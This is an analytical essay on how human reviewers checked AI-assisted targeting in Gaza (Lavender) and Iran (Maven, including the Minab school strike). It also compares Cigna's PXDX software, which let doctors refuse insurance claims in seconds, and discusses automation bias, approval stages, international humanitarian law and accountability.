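The two accounts may describe different levels of command. Several of the denials that Ben Kimon reported concern what the army calls "binding IDF directives", and a unit commander can give instructions that never appear in a directive, or that contradict one. This would fit the differences between units that the New York Times found. Automation bias alone does not easily explain those differences, unless officers in some units happened to trust the machine much more than officers in others.

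The commanders who relaxed the check may have shown automation bias themselves by reading too much into the 90% figure. Or they may have wanted more strikes anyway and found the figure convenient. The technology journalist Brian Merchant takes the second view, telling +972 Magazine that AI gives militaries "a rationale to be more violent, to be more careless". He offers no evidence about what these commanders believed, and no record of their discussions is public.

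### What the testimony supports

Orders best explain why the required check became so short. The officers talk about protocols and permission, they date the change to a particular decision, and other people told the Post about a similar relaxation. But officers who weren't required to examine the intelligence weren't necessarily forbidden to. B.'s checks left most of his shift free, and he could presumably have spent some of that time on doubtful names. Trust in the system, and the view that junior militants were not worth the effort, help explain why officers did no more than the rule required.

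We should be cautious about these explanations, because people are not very reliable judges of why they did something. An officer who feels guilty has a reason to say he was following orders, and one who is proud of his work may prefer to say the machine was accurate. Better evidence would come from records of how long each review took, with dates and reviewers, and from experiments that changed one thing at a time.

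| Explanation | What the records would show | An experiment that would test it | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Each officer's reviews get shorter as he gets used to Lavender, without any new instruction | Give reviewers the same files with and without the score | Training, and the way the software presents its results |
| Incentives | Reviews get shorter when superiors demand more targets or follow-up stops | Tell half the reviewers that someone will recheck their approvals | Who discovers mistakes, and what superiors reward |
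| Orders | Everyone in a unit changes on the same day | Give similar teams different instructions about when to trust the system | The order, and the accountability of whoever gave it |

Records from a single unit might not be enough to separate the causes, because within a few weeks in October 2023 officers were gaining experience with Lavender, superiors were demanding more targets and the army was relaxing its rules. Comparing units that received the new instructions on different dates would help, as would checking whether reviews became longer again when a commander restored the old rule. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams, which could include a commander as well as an operator.

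A remedy aimed at the wrong cause could waste much effort. If orders were the main cause, officers who took a course on automation bias would understand Lavender's weaknesses but still approve its names. If the army changed the order but superiors still judged officers by the number of targets, reviewers might open each file for the required time without really reading it. If officers had a proper rule and good reason to follow it, but trusted the score too much, they could read the whole file and still explain away any evidence that didn't fit the score.

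## Whether later approvals and legal review catch a wrong identification

A hurried identity check would matter less if somebody repeated it properly before the strike. The army says that several other people have to approve a strike after the analyst has finished. In September 2026 a military official told i24NEWS that the whole process has seven stages. Most of the later stages deal with the bomb, the building and the bystanders. A man the analyst misidentified could therefore pass through all of them, even if everyone involved did their job well.

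### The seven stages

The official explained what happens at each stage but did not say where anyone rechecks the evidence that the target is a militant. The last column is therefore an inference from the tasks he described.

| Stage | What goes in | Decision | New look at whether he is a militant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Sources that an analyst gathers and cross-references | Whether to propose him as a target | This is the original check |
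| Intelligence verification | The analyst's material | Whether a separate intelligence officer designates him for targeting | Yes, if the officer examines the evidence as well as the conclusion |
| Operational planning | The designated target | Munition, timing and desired effect | No |
| Legal review | The strike plan | Whether it is lawful, needs conditions or must go back to the planners | Only if a lawyer questions the intelligence |
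| Command decision | Expected civilian harm and military advantage | Whether to approve, restrict or reject the strike | Only if the commander asks |
| Real-time assessment | New surveillance or intelligence | Whether to go ahead, change the strike or cancel it | Rarely, since it mainly shows who and what is at the location |
| Post-strike review | The results of the strike | What a separate unit reports about the outcome | Possibly, but too late for the people in the building |

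After the analyst, only the verifying officer has the job of assessing intelligence about the target's identity. The IDF says in its explainer that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target, but it does not say how much of the evidence he must read. He might read the intercepts themselves or only a short summary before signing.

It is also unclear whether B.'s 20-second check was the analyst's job or the verifying officer's. If he was doing the analyst's job, another intelligence officer should have examined each name after him. If he was the verifying officer, Lavender had in effect replaced the analyst, and nobody after B. was responsible for the identification. +972 Magazine calls him a senior officer, which suggests but does not prove that he was verifying names rather than proposing them.

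According to Elliott, Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser to the army, and his fellow academic Gal Dahan say that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers later review the machine's recommendations more carefully in a "target room". Mimran adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes send targets back. Nobody has published how often doubt about the person's identity was the reason.

Wolf points out that soldiers who meet someone in the field usually have to decide only one thing, either whether he belongs to a group whose members they may attack or whether he is the particular man they are looking for. An army that uses a system like Lavender must decide both, the first when it lists a man and the second when it locates him. Wolf finds that NATO and American targeting procedures do not reflect this distinction. Once an officer has confirmed that the man in the house is the man on the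 list, his colleagues may therefore regard the identification as finished.

### Three checks or one

Suppose that 100 wrong nominations enter the process. If three reviewers work independently and each catches half of the wrong names he sees, 50 remain after the first reviewer, 25 after the next and 12 or 13 at the end. The general formula is:

wrong names left = wrong names at the start × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × (1 − c₃)

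Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the catch rates of the three checks. Someone who chooses a bomb or counts the neighbours has a catch rate of zero for mistaken identity, so his approval doesn't reduce the number of wrong names. If only the first reviewer checks identity, 50 wrong names remain, however careful the other two are.

| How the three checks work | Left after one | Left after two | Left after three |
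|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently catches half | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Only the first examines identity | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All three rely on the same file | 50 | 41 | 36.5 |
| The first hears only a man's voice, and the others each catch half | 98 | 49 | 24.5 |
| The first hears only a man's voice, and the others do not examine identity | 98 | 98 | 98 |

The row about the shared file assumes that half of the wrong names are easy to spot from the file, so any reviewer catches 90% of them, and that the other half are hard, so he catches only 10%. Each reviewer would catch half of the original 100 if he saw them all. But the first reviewer removes most of the easy names, so the other two see mainly hard ones, which look as convincing to them as they did to him. Together the three leave 36 or 37 wrong names, about three times as many as they would if their errors were independent.

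Officers reading the same records would probably all miss some of Lavender's reported mistakes, such as those involving phones that had changed hands. The army would therefore gain more from a reviewer with a new source of information than from another who reads the same records.

Later stages also remove some wrong names by accident. In a Ynet report on the army's defence of its air campaign, defence sources said that hundreds of potential targets were disqualified because of proportionality concerns or because hostages might be present. They did not mention mistaken identity as a reason. Some of those men may not have been militants, and the rejection spared them and their families. But if commanders reject a fifth of all strikes for reasons unrelated to identity, they will reject about a fifth of both the wrong names and the right ones. If 50 wrong names are left, ten drop out, but the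 share of wrong names among the approved strikes stays the same.

### What lawyers and commanders can see

A lawyer reviewing a strike plan can ask whether attacking a militant at this place with this bomb would be lawful. But the lawyer has to open the intelligence file to find out whether the man is a militant, and that takes time.

Elliott estimated how much time the lawyers had. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran accepted 50 as a close estimate of the maximum number of lawyers available on rotation, and Elliott guessed that about ten were working on targets at any one time. Working without breaks, each would have had just under 17 minutes per target. Elliott thinks diligent review was implausible at that rate. But his estimate depends on the guess of ten lawyers, and some of the targets came from lists that the army had prepared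 before the war. The 100 hours were also well before the general approval of Lavender's lists.

Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott's article, replied that not every file needs a lawyer, because commanders and their staff have training in the law. He said he had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and that several times his concerns had averted a mistake that would have killed or injured civilians. So he thinks legal review is valuable but that an army can lawfully do without it in a large war. Elliott answered that Israel defends its air strikes partly by saying that lawyers review them, so it matters whether lawyers did so.

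Accounts of the army's practice differ on whether legal review was routine. The official who spoke to i24NEWS listed it as an ordinary stage. The Algemeiner's *The IDF’s Meticulous Targeting of Hamas in Gaza* (2023), a sympathetic description from the early months of the war, says that the army called in legal experts "when necessary". That remark follows a passage about fighting in Beit Hanoun, where targets could disappear within minutes, so it may apply only to urgent strikes. Bombing a man at home several hours after an alert was usually not urgent in that sense.

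Commanders depend even more on what others tell them. "Analysts don't sit at his table," the official said of the commander, meaning that an analyst does not know how the commander reached his decision. The commander also cannot easily ask an absent analyst how he checked the name. According to the Washington Post's sources, intelligence reports did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm.

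Elliott defends the separation, arguing that staff who want to carry out a strike should not also decide who deserves one. Cox, however, thinks intelligence and operations staff should work closely together, and that a barrier between them would put more civilians at risk. The separation probably matters less for catching a wrong identification than whether operations staff can see how strong the evidence is and send a weak file back.

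### The last look before a strike and the review afterwards

Real-time assessment can save lives. The Jerusalem Post reports that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians unexpectedly appeared near the strike zone. In these cases someone was watching the location and could stop the attack. But a camera can show a child walking up to a building much more easily than it can show that the man inside was wrongly identified as a militant.

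Even the target's presence was not always certain. Screen Daily, reviewing *NAZA*, describes a witness who listened in on two young sisters to find out when their father, a suspected Hamas operative, would be home. The strike killed the girls and the rest of the family, and the witness then discovered that the father had not been there. If this account is accurate, the last assessment failed to establish whether the father was home, a simpler task than deciding whether he belonged to Hamas.

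In April 2024 the army killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, a charity that was delivering food in Gaza. In a statement archived by Airwars, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, called the strike "a mistake that followed a misidentification" at night, in very complex conditions. The case shows that a wrong identification could get as far as an attack, though nothing connects it with Lavender and a single case cannot show how often the army's checks failed.

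That mistake came to light quickly because the victims worked for an international organisation that knew where they were. But if the army has wrongly listed a man as a militant, and reviewers take his status from the file that led to the strike, they will record his death as a success. To discover the error, they would have to investigate him again using evidence from outside that file.

The army says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents. According to JNS's *Israel rejects UN claim it deliberately targeted aid workers*, it published findings in 2026 on five cases involving aid workers, medical personnel and civilians, and ordered criminal investigations in two. Such reviews begin when somebody notices an incident, so they cannot replace a check of ordinary strikes on supposed militants, in which nobody outside the victim's family may know that anything went wrong.

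In its January 2025 reply, the IDF argued that the relevant question is what commanders expected before a strike, not what they learned in hindsight. That is the right standard for judging a commander who acted on the information he had. But an army can learn how often its identifications are wrong only by looking at what happened afterwards.

### Why a good damage estimate does not correct the identity

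The official gave i24NEWS an example of how later stages protect civilians. An analyst may remember a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume the strike went ahead on that basis. But others may have reduced the figure by narrowing the target, changing the weapon or timing, or using newer evacuation data. The official is right that an analyst might not know about these steps, and they can protect the neighbours, but they do not make it less likely that the army has chosen the wrong man.

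Suppose Lavender has marked two men, a militant and a baker, who live in identical houses with five relatives each. A collateral damage estimate excludes the target, so it is five for both houses, and the planner, the lawyer and the commander have no reason to treat them differently.

Telling the commander about the error rate would help little. If five civilians are in the house with the target, a 10% chance that he is a civilian too raises the expected number of civilians to 5.1 and cuts the expected military advantage by a tenth. A commander who would have approved the strike before will probably still approve it. Even a 50% chance raises the number only to 5.5, although it halves the expected advantage. Somebody has to resolve the doubt about who the target is before the commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

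A low estimate of civilian harm can even make a wrong identification more likely to be approved. A strike on a man who lives alone endangers few other people, so it will pass a check on civilian harm more easily than a strike on a man with eight children, whether or not either man is a militant.

The estimates also had flaws. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army used them. It also warned that locating phones by the masts they connect to is inaccurate, especially after power cuts and damage to the network, and could lead commanders to think that few civilians remained in an area. In January 2025 the army replied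 to similar criticism that it uses all the information reasonably available and that its methods have had high accuracy rates. Better population data would improve the count of bystanders but would not correct the identification that put the baker on the list.

### Limits on civilian deaths

The witnesses and the army also disagree about the numbers attached to these estimates. According to The National's *Naza review* (2026), a soldier says in the film that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", meaning that 20 civilian deaths were considered acceptable in an attack on a suspected operative. In the rebuttal Ben Kimon reported, the army denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths, whether 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander.

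The official explained the disagreement by saying that the witness had probably confused permission with an authorisation threshold, the estimate above which a more senior officer has to approve the strike. The army had said the same in January 2025, adding that Western militaries commonly use such thresholds. Cox's account of American practice supports this. He describes the formal collateral damage method as essentially a standard way of finding out which commander has authority to decide. That commander still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

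But the same number can serve both purposes. An order might let a mid-ranking officer approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 civilians and refer anything higher to a general. The officer must still weigh each strike. But if his superiors want more strikes and nobody reviews the ones he can approve himself, he may come to approve all of them, and his soldiers will reasonably describe 20 as the permitted number.

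The Jerusalem Post reports that when the army sets a formula for how many civilian deaths per Hamas official are acceptable, the formula is "never meant to lead to an automatic approval". This suggests that the army did link numbers to targets, at least at times. The army's denial does not rule this out, because it covers only automatic authorisation.

Approval records could show whether commanders weighed each case or treated 20 expected civilian deaths as an allowance. Commanders who weighed each case should have rejected many strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill 15 or 18 civilians, since those targets had little military value. If they used 20 as an allowance, they would have approved nearly everything up to that number and very little above it.

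The army said in January 2025 that it had never authorised an attack aimed only at a single Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. This conflicts with the witness's figure of 200 if commanders ever used it, but it does not address the dispute about 15 or 20 for a junior militant.

In *NAZA's allegation of a system*, an opinion article defending the army, Grobman (2026) objects that an estimate of civilian deaths covers only one side of the proportionality test. He is right that 20 expected deaths do not make a strike unlawful without information about the target's importance. But the other side of the test is military advantage, and the officers said that junior militants mattered little. If commanders agreed, it is hard to see what advantage could justify 15 or 20 civilian deaths.

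Under thresholds of this kind, the strikes that endanger the most bystanders go to senior officers. The Algemeiner describes a similar rule requiring the area commander, or sometimes the chief of staff, to approve targets near hospitals, schools and mosques. The army's explainer and its reply to the Times describe no comparable rule for a target whose identification is weak. The decision to strike a doubtfully identified person in a nearly empty house could therefore stay at the lowest level of command.

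### What the law requires

An attacker has to determine whether the target is lawful before considering proportionality, and sparing bystanders does not make a strike on a civilian lawful.

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian in danger. He imagines an army that studies a factory carefully and correctly concludes that attacking it is lawful. To protect its pilots, the army then orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot tell the factory from similar civilian ones. The careful legal work is useless if they hit the wrong building. Lavender's reported use raises the same problem in reverse, because an army can list a man carelessly and then track him carefully to the right house.

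Wolf allows an army to weigh the military burden of a precaution against its benefit to civilians. But he allows the army to skip a precaution as too burdensome only if the attack would still satisfy the basic rules of distinction and proportionality without it. A shortage of analysts does not allow an army to attack people without distinguishing fighters from civilians.

Human Rights Watch argues that scoring the general population replaces the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt with a presumption that they are a lawful target. A score has this effect when officers treat everyone above the threshold as a militant unless they notice something wrong, such as a woman's voice, but not when it is used only to decide whom an analyst should investigate.

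The presumption cannot require certainty, since intelligence in war never provides it. The rule sets no percentage for how certain an attacker must be. A sensible reading is that an attacker must make any feasible check that could resolve the doubt, and hold fire if serious doubt remains.

The law considers what an attacker knew and could have found out, so a wrong identification does not by itself prove a violation. An analyst may check a file thoroughly and still be deceived. An officer who approves a name without checking it has failed in his duty, even if the man turns out to be a militant.

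### Whether the reported practice broke the law

Human Rights Watch concludes that if officers acted on Lavender's output without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information, and the attacks harmed civilians, Israeli forces violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes. It says it could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far the army combined them with other intelligence. The legal conclusion is well founded, but it depends on facts that only the army's files can establish.

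Emelie Andersin, a legal researcher at Leiden University, argues in *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published on the Lieber Institute's forum Articles of War, that a check of the target's sex can never satisfy the principle of distinction, even if officers relied on it only occasionally. She must be right if nobody else examined the evidence. If a second officer read the whole file, the army could argue that B.'s check was just a useless extra step. Andersin relies on the source who said that nothing existed to catch such mistakes, a claim about more than his own work.

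Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, make the broadest case. Their research paper *Automating civilian harm*, which they discuss in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, concludes that the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. They fault the method, which turns statistical similarity to known militants into a list of targets, as well as officers who checked too quickly. In the summary of his talk *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak (2026) calls civilian harm the "actual goal" of such systems.

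That last claim is much harder to support than the legal one. The officers described an army that wanted to kill militants and accepted many civilian deaths. That can be unlawful even if harming civilians is not the aim. The method can also be lawful in some uses. Wolf quotes Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, as saying in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that an analyst could do the same task by hand, though usually less quickly and comprehensively. If an analyst may look for suspects by studying their contacts, he may presumably use software to help, as long as he verifies what it finds.

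The army's defenders say critics are judging a long process by its beginning. The Lieber Institute's survey of the legal debate, *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), cites Israeli experts who place these tools at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorising a target. Grobman adds that 24 witnesses can truthfully describe what they saw without establishing what the whole institution did. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports the army's complaint that the film omits the planners, legal advisers and commanders who take part.

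It is fair to judge the process as a whole, because a poor first check can be lawful if a good one follows. But the army has not pointed to a later stage that would have caught a civilian man with a convincing score. In January 2025 it suggested that commanders might have rejected such cases, but cited no instance of this.

The argument about feasibility has a similar weakness. In discussing how it estimates civilian casualties, the army conceded that officers could not use some measures in certain phases of the war, and said this did not violate the law. But on identification, the army says its rules always required an independent examination by an analyst. It would be difficult to maintain this and also argue that the war left no time for the examination.

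The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an interview about Woodcock's doctoral thesis, raises a longer-term concern about open-ended terms such as "feasible precautions" and "excessive" harm, which get their meaning partly from how people interpret and apply them. If armies come to regard a few seconds as a normal review, a commander who demands half an hour may start to look unreasonable.

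On the reported facts, a unit very probably breached the duty to verify if it treated a listing in Lavender as enough and nobody later examined the evidence, but probably did not if it waited until it had heard the man discuss his own role in Hamas's military wing. Judging any particular strike would require the file on it.

### Many signatures and no one answerable

In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask who should be held responsible when an AI system contributes to a crime. They list programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders and the commanders' superiors, and say existing humanitarian law does not handle such cases well.

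The baker's death shows why. The analyst followed the protocol and left any doubts to the verifying officer, who trusted a tool that had passed a test. The planner chose a bomb for a target others had designated, the lawyer reviewed a plan that described the target as a militant, and the commander relied on his intelligence staff. The engineers never saw the baker's name. All of them could be telling the truth, and each could point to someone better placed to notice the mistake.

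Soldiers in the film describe their work in much this way. Grobman quotes one who says "My role is technical" and another who calls himself a "small cog". He takes these remarks as evidence that the witnesses knew only part of the process. The remarks also suggest that someone who knows only part of it can easily feel that the outcome is not his doing.

The Lieber Institute survey observes that the debate focuses on soldiers and machines and overlooks the engineers' role. Engineers choose the training data, and their choices affect thousands of names. Human Rights Watch says machine learning systems lack the documentation needed to apportion responsibility, but insists that the people who own, develop and use them are still responsible.

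Extra approvals can also make each officer less careful, because he knows that others will check the file. An official quoted by Ynet said that every officer in the process has the authority to halt a strike, which is a protection if officers use it. Suppose that one reviewer alone would catch half of 100 wrong names, leaving 50. If three reviewers rely on each other and each catches only a fifth of the wrong names that reach him, about 51 remain.

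Investigators of a single strike may find no one at fault if everyone followed the rules. They would then have to look at whoever made the rules. Wolf cites a report to the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that says a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets. Under that standard, a commander who decided that a listing was enough would have to answer for that decision, even if he never saw the baker's file.

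Reviewing strikes one at a time also hides the total number of civilians they are expected to kill. The army's procedures require each strike to be assessed individually, and the IDF says that the law does not limit the number or pace of lawful strikes. But 1,000 strikes that are each expected to kill five civilians would together kill about 5,000, and no officer who approves them has to consider that total. The daily cap that the New York Times reported addressed the total, but it lasted only two days.

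Identification errors add up in the same way. If 5% of the 1,000 targets are the wrong people, 50 files describe a civilian as a militant. Each may look in order to the officer who signs it, and he has no way of knowing that it is one of the 50. Wolf treats the choice of a method for classifying people as a stage with its own duty to take precautions. The commander who makes that choice is deciding about all 1,000 names at once, so he can ask beforehand how many are likely to be wrong.

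## Fast approvals elsewhere: American strikes on Iran and insurance claims

Two cases from elsewhere help test whether the short checks that B. described are peculiar to one army in one war. In 2026 the United States bombed Iran with the help of the Maven targeting system, and on the first day missiles hit a school. Four years earlier, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna turned down hundreds of thousands of claims without opening a patient's file, using software that involved no machine learning.

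### A thousand targets in a day

The American campaign began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the official number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000 (U.S. Army, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, reported more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days in his written testimony to Congress (Cooper, 2026, *STATEMENT FROM ADM. BRAD COOPER BEFORE THE HOUSE COMMITTEE ON ARMED SERVICES*). That is about 355 a day, compared with about 430 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza.

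The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon, combines intelligence from many sources on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. A person can then confirm the label, compare the available weapons and order the strike in the same program. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help analysts search documents and look for patterns.

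Maven lets an army do this work with far fewer people. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000.

"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said on 11 March, in remarks quoted by DefenseScoop. He added that AI tools could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true, but they leave open how long anyone looked at a target before approving it.

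Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets would not show how long people spent reviewing each one either. Caine said planners had worked on this set of targets for months and in some cases years, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people would normally have gone over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

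Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets. If 20 reviewers worked 12-hour shifts for two days, the formula used for Lavender gives about 29 minutes of review time for each of 1,000 targets. With 2,000 reviewers, it gives 48 hours per target. A military that uses software to cut staff while also seeking more targets gives up much of the time it could have spent checking them.

It is also unclear how many of the targets Maven chose. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That is hard to reconcile with years of preparation, unless the software was mostly selecting from a list that people had already compiled. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a role closer to selection, with officials saying they used Maven to identify the top-priority targets and help choose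 weapons.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. By June the United States had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, but it had not officially admitted causing the deaths.

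*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays American press reports about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. According to the report, the military had classified the site as a military facility years before. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, crediting the Los Angeles Times, describes the same two failures, a missed note and systems that did not exchange information.

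The database therefore still described a military site seven years later. A person familiar with the preliminary inquiry said that Central Command had used coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Washington Post (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

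The Minab record had apparently been right once and became wrong when the use of the site changed, much as phone data in Gaza became wrong when phones changed hands. Reading such a record slowly would only have made a reviewer more confident in it. He needed to compare it with a recent image, since the walls and football pitch were visible from space. Albergotti writes that the final reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images.

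We don't know what those reviewers opened, so we can't say that anyone approved the school as a target in seconds. They may have spent a long time on the wrong material.

### Whether AI caused the error

Nobody has shown that AI caused the strike on the school. The outdated record, the note that never reached the main database and the failure to check again are enough to explain why the school was on a target list, and all three could have happened without AI. *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*, published by torre.news, says the New York Times reported in March that preliminary findings made it "unlikely" that new AI tools were the primary cause. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

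But AI may have contributed to the failure to catch the mistake. According to reports that 凤凰网 relayed in September, investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

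If this account is right, some staff relied on the software for a check that nobody had confirmed it performed. This would be the kind of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Lavender's reviewers had no chance to show that kind of bias.

The September account doesn't contradict the finding from March, because overreliance on Maven could have been a contributing cause without being the primary one. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If true, this would not change much, because software that draws on a database listing a school as a naval base can be expected to recommend it. To judge AI's role, we would need to know whether somebody would have looked at a recent image without Maven, which is much harder to establish.

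The inquiry may contain the answer. Egypt Independent reports that an official told CNN the findings had reached Central Command in April, and that they had been delayed since then because failures going back years needed to be examined. In July, AP (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. The Pentagon then planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and it does not appear to have been released so far. A United Nations mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, EconoTimes reports.

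The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. It still can't correct the official databases by itself. The changes suggest that the staff who expected such warnings in February expected more than Maven could reliably do.

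### Claims refused at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of a Cigna system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed the tests and treatments it would accept for particular illnesses. If a claim's procedure was not on the list for its diagnosis, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a company doctor to sign.

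PXDX matched codes by rule. It didn't learn from examples or score patients. In the terms used for Lavender, each claim marked for refusal was a nomination, and a doctor approved the nomination by refusing the claim.

According to Cigna's documents, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000, which would take 40 hours at the average speed. Two colleagues refused more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, so the three made most of the refusals.

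Even the average of 1.2 seconds overstates the attention each claim received. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records. The average is the time it took to submit the batches, divided by the number of claims in them. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..." which is a fifth of a second per claim.

Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes per case for requests to approve expensive treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Doctors complained that this was too little time to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PXDX refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 62 doctors working full time for the two months.

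The evidence for these short checks is stronger than the evidence about Lavender, because the numbers come from Cigna's own spreadsheets and Alan Muney, the former executive who led the design of PXDX, spoke under his own name. Muney, a former pediatrician, told ProPublica that no "doc or nurse" reviewed the claims. He defended the arrangement as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and said that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

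His argument depends on how little a small claim is worth compared with the cost of refusing it. Processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these tests, so Cigna used to pay such claims without looking at them. PXDX made it just as cheap to refuse them without looking. In 2014 the company added a test for nerve damage to the list, after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. That one change created thousands of nominations, much as a lower threshold did for Lavender.

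### Cigna's reply and the patients' appeals

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. A spokesperson also called the report a "mischaracterization", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. But when ProPublica asked about the numbers in the spreadsheet, the company did not answer in detail. PXDX may well have sped up payment for claims that matched the list, but that would not show how the doctors handled the rest.

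The company also pointed out that PXDX reviews took place after patients had received their care, so a refusal affected only who paid. This makes the harm far smaller than in either war. The rule may also have been right in most cases, but nobody has published the share of PXDX refusals that were wrong.

The rule is flawed because whether a test is necessary can depend on facts that the codes leave out. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

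Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals, and 285,000 refusals would stand even if every appeal succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the refusals, or 30,000, were wrong. If wrongly refused patients were no more likely to appeal than others, appeals could correct 1,500 of these errors. If they made all the appeals, the number could reach 15,000, or half.

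Successful appeals are also a poor guide to how many refusals were wrong. A letter from Congress to Cigna, which ProPublica reported in 2023, noted that appeals had overturned about 80% of certain refusals. Those refusals concerned treatment that needed advance approval, not PXDX claims, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. Cigna had refused to pay for an ultrasound for one and a vitamin D test for the other, according to HealthLeaders. The members argued that the company had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna responded that it uses the technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. The complaint contains the same 1.2-second figure that ProPublica had published, so it is not independent evidence of how fast the doctors worked, and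 its allegations are not court findings.

The dispute is about what the doctor's signature was for. If PXDX only caught clerical errors, a doctor would have had nothing to add. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, automatically block wrongly coded claims, but that system does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna wrote to van Terheyden that his test was "not medically necessary", a medical judgement that many states require a doctor to make. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely approved the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

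### The three cases side by side

| | Lavender, by the officers' account | American strikes on Iran | Cigna's PXDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Scored people by their resemblance to known militants | Combined intelligence, marked possible targets and helped rank them | Compared two codes with a fixed list |
| Volume | Up to 37,000 names | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | More than 300,000 refusals in two months |
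| Time per case | 20 seconds for one officer's identity check | Unknown | 1.2 seconds on average |
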